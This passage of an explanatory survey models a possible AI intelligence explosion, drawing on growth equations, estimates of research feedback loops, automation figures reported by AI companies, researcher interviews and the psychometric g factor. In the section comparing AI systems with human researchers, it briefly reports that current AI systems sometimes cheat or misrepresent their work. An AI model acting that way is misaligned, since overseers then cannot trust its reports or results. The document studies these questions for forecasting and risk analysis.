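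Some economists choose equations that make such infinities impossible. Sandberg objects that a model can be useful without holding forever, and he would judge it by how well it fits past and present growth.

The model most often applied to AI comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 and made explosive growth harder to achieve. It belongs to what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory. Its central equation is

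d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant for their productivity. The exponent *λ*, normally at most 1, allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent *β*, which is above 0, measures how much harder it becomes to raise technology by a given percentage as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the growing number of people working on it.

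For AI research, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency. Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour depends on how much compute they have, *C*, and how efficiently they use it, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this for *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

With compute fixed, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself, the kind of equation Moravec studied. Growth speeds up without limit if that power, 1 + *λ* − *β*, is above 1, that is, if *λ* is larger than *β*. A gain in efficiency adds research labour but also uses up some of the easier ideas, and progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger.

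The same condition can be written with *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate. In Jones's equation, technology then settles into growth at *λ*/*β* times that rate, so it doubles *λ*/*β* times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio is *r*. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort leads to one and a half doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, those one and a half doublings of efficiency are also one and a half doublings of research labour, and each round feeds a larger one. If *r* is below 1, each round feeds a smaller one. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. His number and *λ*/*β* usually differ, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

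Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, so that the exponent is 1.2 and *r* is 1.5. When efficiency has doubled, it grows 2^1.2 times as fast, but the next doubling has to add twice as much, so it takes 2/2^1.2, or about 0.87, times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 months and the tenth takes 3.4. The formula *D*/(1 − *q*) gives infinite efficiency about 93 months after the start.

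With the values swapped, *λ* is 0.4, *β* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.67, and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. The second takes 13.8 months and the tenth almost 42. In the following totals, the two cases separate slowly at first but end up far apart.

| Total gain in efficiency | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (1 doubling) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
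| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 46 months | 60 months | 81 months |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 87 months | 240 months | 1,210 months |
| Infinite | 93 months | never | never |

Even in the slow case, efficiency increases more than a thousandfold in about 20 years. The model has no ceiling, so progress never stops, though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

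*r* alone also doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be, so two studies could agree exactly on *r* and still imply very different speeds. With *λ* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, *r* is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 179 months instead of 93.

In Bostrom's model, growth equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. In the terms used here, optimisation power is *δL*^*λ* and recalcitrance is *A*^(*β*−1). Recalcitrance falls whenever *β* is below 1, so it falls in both worked cases, although growth accelerates in only one. Falling recalcitrance guarantees acceleration in Bostrom's version because optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, recalcitrance has to fall faster to compensate.

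Thorstad points out that ideas get harder to find, but in the model progress can still accelerate when they do. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through roughly 21 doublings while annual research effort doubled about four times. On the model's assumptions, that gives an *r* of about 5, so progress would have accelerated if chips had supplied all the labour for their own improvement. This calculation ignores the factories that chips also need. Finding out whether *r* is above 1 for AI research requires data on AI.

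So far, this section has assumed that compute is fixed. A single increase in compute makes research faster but doesn't change the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If compute grows steadily, then in the slow case, where *r* is 0.67, efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as compute, and the doublings stop getting longer. Although the feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, this growth rate is three times what human researchers would produce if their numbers grew as fast as compute.

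The loop can also strengthen if better AI leads to more compute, for example because companies earn more and buy more chips. In the slow case, progress would accelerate if compute grew faster than the square root of efficiency. Sandberg describes a similar result in economic models where capital and knowledge together can produce explosive growth, though neither could alone. But new chips take much longer to arrive than new software, and Jones's equation doesn't include this delay.

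### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of the particular equation. More generally, let capability grow at a rate *f*(*A*) that depends on its current level in any way, provided the rate is always positive. The time needed to gain a small amount d*A* is d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives

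*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to ∞

Growth is singular, meaning that capability reaches infinity in a finite time, only if this total is finite. The total is finite for *f*(*A*) = *A*². It is infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, so capability stays finite at every date, although it still grows faster than any exponential. If the logarithm is natural and capability starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

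In Ord's example, *A* log *A* could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log *A*, because the others' discoveries help a little. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same formula, and Sandberg quotes him as saying that it is hard to justify theoretically why knowledge should grow as a power of itself greater than 1. But the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth below that range.

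Generation time widens that range greatly. A better system can't do any research until somebody finishes it, but differential equations assume that every improvement immediately helps with the next one. If *f*(*A*) = *A*² again, with *A* = 1 at the start, and each generation lasts a year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. In the stepwise version, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than 3 million. It grows ever more steeply but stays finite after any finite number of years, because each step adds a finite amount.

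Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th generation and Δ*A*ₙ the gain it brings. Ord's theorem states that, when capability grows in such steps, it has a singularity if and only if

- the sum of all the *T*ₙ is finite, and
- the sum of all the Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

The proof has three cases. If the first condition fails, only finitely many generations are complete by any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the second fails, the total gain never passes some fixed level, however many generations there are. If both hold, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and their combined gain passes every level before that date.

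Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite total. Generations that last 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on take two years in all, but generations that last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on take forever, even though each is shorter than the last. In Solomonoff's toy model, each generation is half as long as the one before, so the total is finite. When generations shorten this fast, the gain from each one need not increase, and may even shrink, as long as the gains add up to infinity.

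The theorem classifies growth by whether it reaches infinity, which can be a poor guide to how dramatic the growth is. Ord compares two processes that both start with a capability of 1. In the first, the *n*th generation lasts 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2^*A*. In the second, it lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n*. Only the second is singular, reaching infinity after about a century. But after little more than two years, capability is a 620-digit number in the first process and about 3 in the second.

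Doubling time depends on both generation time and the size of each generation's gain. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If the gains grow quickly enough, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability does not become infinite in a finite time.

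Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Improving the main training run of a language model takes months, and rewriting the software around it can take seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they should soon run out of improvements unless the rest changes too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's dependence on a frozen model supports this. Ord concludes that, by default, we should expect explosive progress to be faster than exponential but not singular.

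If each generation takes some minimum time, speed never becomes infinite, but it can still grow explosively. Suppose the doublings in Solomonoff's toy model take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and then 3 months each. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas in the original model they are infinitely fast. After ten years, they are more than 500 million times as fast.

### Phases and ceilings

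If generation time has a minimum and each generation improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases:

- At first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generations, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
- When generations can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
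- Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

Suppose each generation is 50% better than the one before. With one generation a year, capability increases 1.5-fold annually. With one a month, it increases about 130-fold. Growth accelerates while generations shorten from a year to a month, and a singular equation might fit that period very well. But a forecaster who extended the curve would wrongly predict infinite capability at a finite date. This example also assumes that the gain stays at 50%. If gains shrank as fast as generations shortened, growth would not accelerate at all.

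Ord lists several possible limits on self-improvement. The highest is the limit of what intelligence alone can do, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and cannot predict every chaotic system. Below that is the most intelligence that the available matter and energy can support. The best possible silicon chips might fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural networks might make poor use of those chips. Training data could also limit progress, because much of what people know about some fields has never been recorded. Finally, the first system in the chain might have flaws that stop it from reaching even these lower limits.

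The kind of machine that exists at the end would depend on which limit self-improvement reaches first. If poor data stalls the process, the result might be a brilliant programmer that is mediocre in other fields, rather than the practically omniscient machine that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume. Two explosions that began with different systems might also end at different levels.

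Progress could hit a ceiling soon even if that ceiling is far above today's systems. In the fast worked case, where the equation reaches infinity after 93 months, a ceiling at a thousand times today's level would take effect within about 70 months. The equation would be accurate for most of the 93 months, then fail. Progress might instead slow down because systems become harder to manage as they grow. In a model of cities that Sandberg describes, growth eventually outruns resources, and only an innovation can prevent collapse. Larger cities reach the next crisis sooner, so innovations have to come at ever shorter intervals. That would eventually become impossible if each new generation took some minimum time to produce.

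Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of a July interview on Wiblin's podcast (2026). In his paper, he warns against finding this too reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers.

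The models also imply that no finite set of measurements can settle whether growth is singular without strong assumptions about the equation, because the answer depends on the whole future course of the loop. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never reach infinity, even though the first three months look like the start of singular growth. Ord still counts rising returns as some evidence for an explosion, and proposes that AI companies report their generation times too. Measurements of AI progress are also rough, and near the border between speeding up and slowing down, a small error in *λ* or *β* reverses the long-run forecast.

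## How strong is the feedback loop in AI research now?

If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up with *r* above 1 and slow down with *r* below 1. At present people still do much of the research, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much a better AI system helps them. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into a condition that an AI company could check against its own records. They multiply three elasticities (an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%):

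- the return to research, which is *r* for a research effort that includes human labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers;
- the boost from better AI, or how much research effort rises as AI systems become more capable;
- the gain from efficiency, or how much more capable AI systems become as algorithms become more efficient.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

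### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort seems to triple as well, since staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Because the two grow at about the same rate, the return to research is about 1. To estimate how much efficiency adds to capability, they compare models. Each doubling of training compute goes with roughly 4.5 more points on the index, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

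With a return of 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort. Each doubling of efficiency comes with 4.5 points, so reaching the threshold requires those 4.5 points to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

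The estimate of the actual boost is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which puts the product of the three elasticities at about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

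Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains. Over 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the current figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the boost to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

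The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting the whole development process. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough to sustain the loop. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is therefore a best guess from poor data.

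Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the boost, based on spending. According to older studies, a point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more compute for running AI researchers. If a company spends its money where it helps research most, the effect of this compute on research is proportional to its share of the research budget. For each point to boost research by 15%, that share would have to be half the budget if a point is worth 30% more compute, and the entire budget if it is worth 15% more. No company has published the share, which is one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to release. Publishing it would reveal little about how a company's models work.

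### What the companies report about automation

Other figures published by the companies look more dramatic. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google report using AI in nearly all their technical work, but give no comparable percentages.

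AI can write a large share of the code while speeding up researchers' work only modestly. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of researchers' time, and AI now does four-fifths of it instantly. That saves 32% of their time, so they get through the same work about 1.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but an extra line may be worth less when it takes almost no effort to write.

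The 26% figure is closer to the input the model requires. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a fourfold gain would have to come from AI's help with the remaining tasks, or from work that nobody would have done before. Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks AI has taken over or how much they matter.

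Direct comparisons between AI systems and human researchers have had mixed results. In an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. AI systems also tend to beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem. But they often fail at difficult debugging, and GPT-6 cannot do some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that doing well on a test does not always speed up real projects.

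### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate much more of AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. They list four obstacles that could still prevent an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and processes that take a long time however good the researchers are.

The automated workforce facing these frictions could be enormous. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so these chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. They also assume an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

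Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most widely used estimates. It compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a measure of research effort, for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for reinforcement learning is the least certain, with a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71.

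Paper counts are a crude measure, because a count of language papers leaves out the vision research that contributed to the design of language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second calculation from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models about threefold. Weighting compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of research costs, gives an *r* of about 0.96.

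In the same appendix, Ho and Whitfill consider the case where AI takes over research on a fixed stock of chips, so that only labour grows. The two-thirds of research effort that comes from compute then does not grow. If labour can partly make up for missing compute, the effective *r* is a third of the original figure, and every central estimate drops below 1.

| Data | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval | *r* with compute fixed |
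|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.6 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | not given | 0.3 |

Chan and colleagues use the unreduced estimates and leave out compute, which they treat as a separate friction. They average the values for the three fields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. This holds only if *r* stays the same and nothing else slows progress.

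A *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate one another's work. But the timing does not depend heavily on *λ*, since with *λ* = 1 and the same *r*, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. A more serious problem is that the original equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, so the tenfold pace arrives just before the model must break down.

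Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why the true *r* might differ from these estimates. It would be lower if rapid growth in compute caused some of the progress credited to researchers. It would be higher if it included improvements made after a model's main training run, which most estimates ignore. The estimates also concern training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a model runs, and nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns in both.

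### Compute for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its products, and most of the rest went into experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results, or they might design better experiments and need fewer.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A high value means companies can easily replace one with the other. A value of zero means they need both in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

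In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. In their alternative model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and *σ* comes out close to zero, which means extra labour can hardly make up for scarce compute. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, while the compute available for experiments has grown about threefold. If experiments must keep up with the training runs, a company can run fewer of them each year even though it owns more chips. More efficient algorithms do not solve this problem by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

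The study is inconclusive because its data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right. Researchers already use very small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. But some improvements show their value only at scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more at larger scale. If future improvements are similar, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover better algorithms but be unable to benefit from most of them.

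Even if compute and labour are complements, a large speed-up may be possible despite a shortage of compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post, uses a standard economic formula in which a number *ρ* below zero means that each input limits the usefulness of the other. With *ρ* = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress about 30 times. The result is very sensitive to *ρ*: in the simplest version, where compute and labour start with equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2 to the power of −1/*ρ*, which is 32 for −0.2, 1,024 for −0.1 and only 2 for −1. A thirtyfold speed-up that lasted a few months would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, but a twofold one would not.

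Ho and Whitfill think better evidence will have to come from experiments. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve, or test how often an innovation that works in a small model still works in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

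Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. AI research offers many such checks, so a shortage of human-written text may limit models less there than in biology, where a laboratory test can take weeks.

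### Tasks that resist automation

Research may also stall on whatever AI still cannot do, a possibility that Tadepalli's October 2026 model addresses. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

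The model therefore divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on them per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes so efficient that its labour is practically unlimited. If every task is strictly necessary, research can speed up at most tenfold, which is Thorstad's limit. Tadepalli's central assumption is that extra work on some tasks can partly compensate for too little on others, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Under either assumption, the limit rises further only if AI learns to do more of the tasks. If AI instead learns to do more and more tasks but never becomes more efficient, the same chips have to cover a wider range of work, and the number of automated researchers never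 grows.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, the work that AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, so the return for efficiency is barely above the threshold.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth in capability from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more compute. In METR's set of 96 timed tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that was previously too long for it. The resulting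 return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

The capability figure depends on the assumption that METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI company, but METR chose them because it could time and score them. If real research contains more very long tasks than METR's set does, or more tasks that are hard for reasons other than length, each doubling of the time horizon automates less of the remaining work.

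To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. The return was between 0.45 and 2.52 for efficiency in 95% of the runs, and between 0.60 and 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, since the inputs only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, which is a more robust result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

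The model leaves out compute for experiments. If that turned out to be a third requirement, fewer than 49% of the runs would end in an explosion. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI automates all research, and it treats a superhuman sense of which ideas to pursue as just another gain in efficiency. Changing either assumption might make an explosion more likely.

Uneven automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, a system depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half of the computation, even an infinitely good version of that one only doubles the efficiency of the whole system. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company might see several months of very large gains before the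 unimproved parts accounted for most of the computation.

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic, though their evidence is indirect. They cite a theoretical study of automation in both hardware and software, in which automating tasks quickly enough can cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. They acknowledge that nobody has measured which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much these will slow the rest.

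### Training runs and other slow steps

Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit the loop. In their projection, however, the time needed to double efficiency falls to about two weeks by the ninth doubling, far less than a large training run takes. To keep up that pace, developers would have to get most of their gains by improving models they had already trained, or shorten training runs drastically.

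More efficient training would help the feedback loop, because a model could reach a given level of ability sooner. But companies have usually used such gains to train larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to choose between a short training run for a slightly better model and a long one for a much better model.

Jones's equation ignores delays in research, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort would grow many times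 over within a few years, and nobody has tested the equation on growth that fast.

### What AI researchers expect

With so little direct evidence, researchers' own views are worth considering. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and current and former staff of leading AI companies. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

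They disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected to need new ideas. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

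Constraints that could slow or change the path to automated research came up in 16 interviews, with compute mentioned in 11 and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can easily produce many. One company researcher thought a model must be able to rank its own answers before it can improve without people, and said models had only recently become able to do this. Good had stated much the same requirement in 1959.

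The interviews show how informed people reason about the loop, but they are weak evidence about its strength. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers found some of them through their writing on recursive self-improvement. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

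Forecasters who had to give numbers were more cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and people with a strong record in general forecasting estimated how likely it was that effective compute (the amount of compute combined with the efficiency of algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the general forecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because full automation would not guarantee such an acceleration.

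## Is intelligence a single thing that can be measured?

Many of the arguments so far put intelligence or capability on a single scale. Chalmers's chain has each machine exceed its creator by a fixed ratio, Bostrom's equation contains one quantity *I*, and the 15% threshold for AI research is defined per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Whether such a scale exists is a separate question from whether the explosion argument needs one. Psychologists have debated for more than a century whether human intelligence can be put on a single scale, and researchers now apply the same statistical methods to machines.

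### The general factor in human tests

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*, explains the pattern. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on test *j*, measured relative to the average, is

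*z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g* + *e*ⱼ

The loading *λ*ⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. The last term covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so a statistician can estimate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles reproduce all three correlations. Three loadings can fit almost any three correlations, so checking the model requires more tests. With ten tests, ten loadings have to account for 45 correlations.

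A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. Sets of tests that psychologists designed independently give versions of *g* that correlate with one another above 0.95, and *g* predicts education, job performance and health.

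The correlations are well established, but people disagree about their cause. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity in the mind that produces the regularity. Spearman believed in psychological *g* and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Later explanations include the speed or efficiency of the brain.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any such capacity. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent components and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 components and each test uses 50, two tests chosen at random will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for about 55% of the variance, well inside the range for real tests, even though the mind in this example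 has no general capacity. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. In both theories, *g* summarises a person's abilities but does not cause them.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone objected in 1938 that one factor hides useful detail. Factor analysis treats each test as an arrow, and the more strongly two tests correlate, the smaller the angle between their arrows. Spearman's *g* is an axis through the middle of all the arrows. Thurstone rotated the axes so that each passed close to a cluster of arrows, and arrived at several "primary mental abilities", such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation. The rotated axes reproduce the correlations exactly as well as the original ones, so there is no purely mathematical reason to prefer either set.

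The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould put this point at the centre of his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*, which accused psychologists of treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing inside the head. Critics such as the psychologists Arthur Jensen and John Carroll replied that Thurstone's abilities themselves correlate, so a general factor reappears one level up, and that scientists often work with quantities nobody can observe directly. Carroll's survey of earlier studies placed *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The critics were right that *g* is more than an accident of how one draws the axes, but factor analysis cannot show that *g* is a cause, as Gould argued, because Thomson's imaginary mind would also produce a general factor at the top of the hierarchy.

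### Why a human factor may not fit other minds

Factor analysis works only on differences within the group tested, so whatever people share equally cannot appear as a factor. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test has language, eyesight and a working memory. A machine might lack one of these and fail for a reason that no human factor describes.

Correlations can also change when the group changes. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and has no vocabulary, so adding enough calculators to the sample would turn the correlation negative. The human data would still be correct, but they describe how people differ from one another, not how people differ from calculators.

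Another problem with IQ scores is that they are relative. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that testers scale the scores to make the average of some group 100, so an IQ of 130 gives a person's rank among people. They wanted an absolute measure for machines, whose abilities may differ by orders of magnitude and change with every new model.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

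The two computer scientists started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game, a maze or a market. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*

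- *π* is the agent, defined by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- *μ* is an environment, defined by how likely each observation and reward is after any given history.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
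- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each additional bit.

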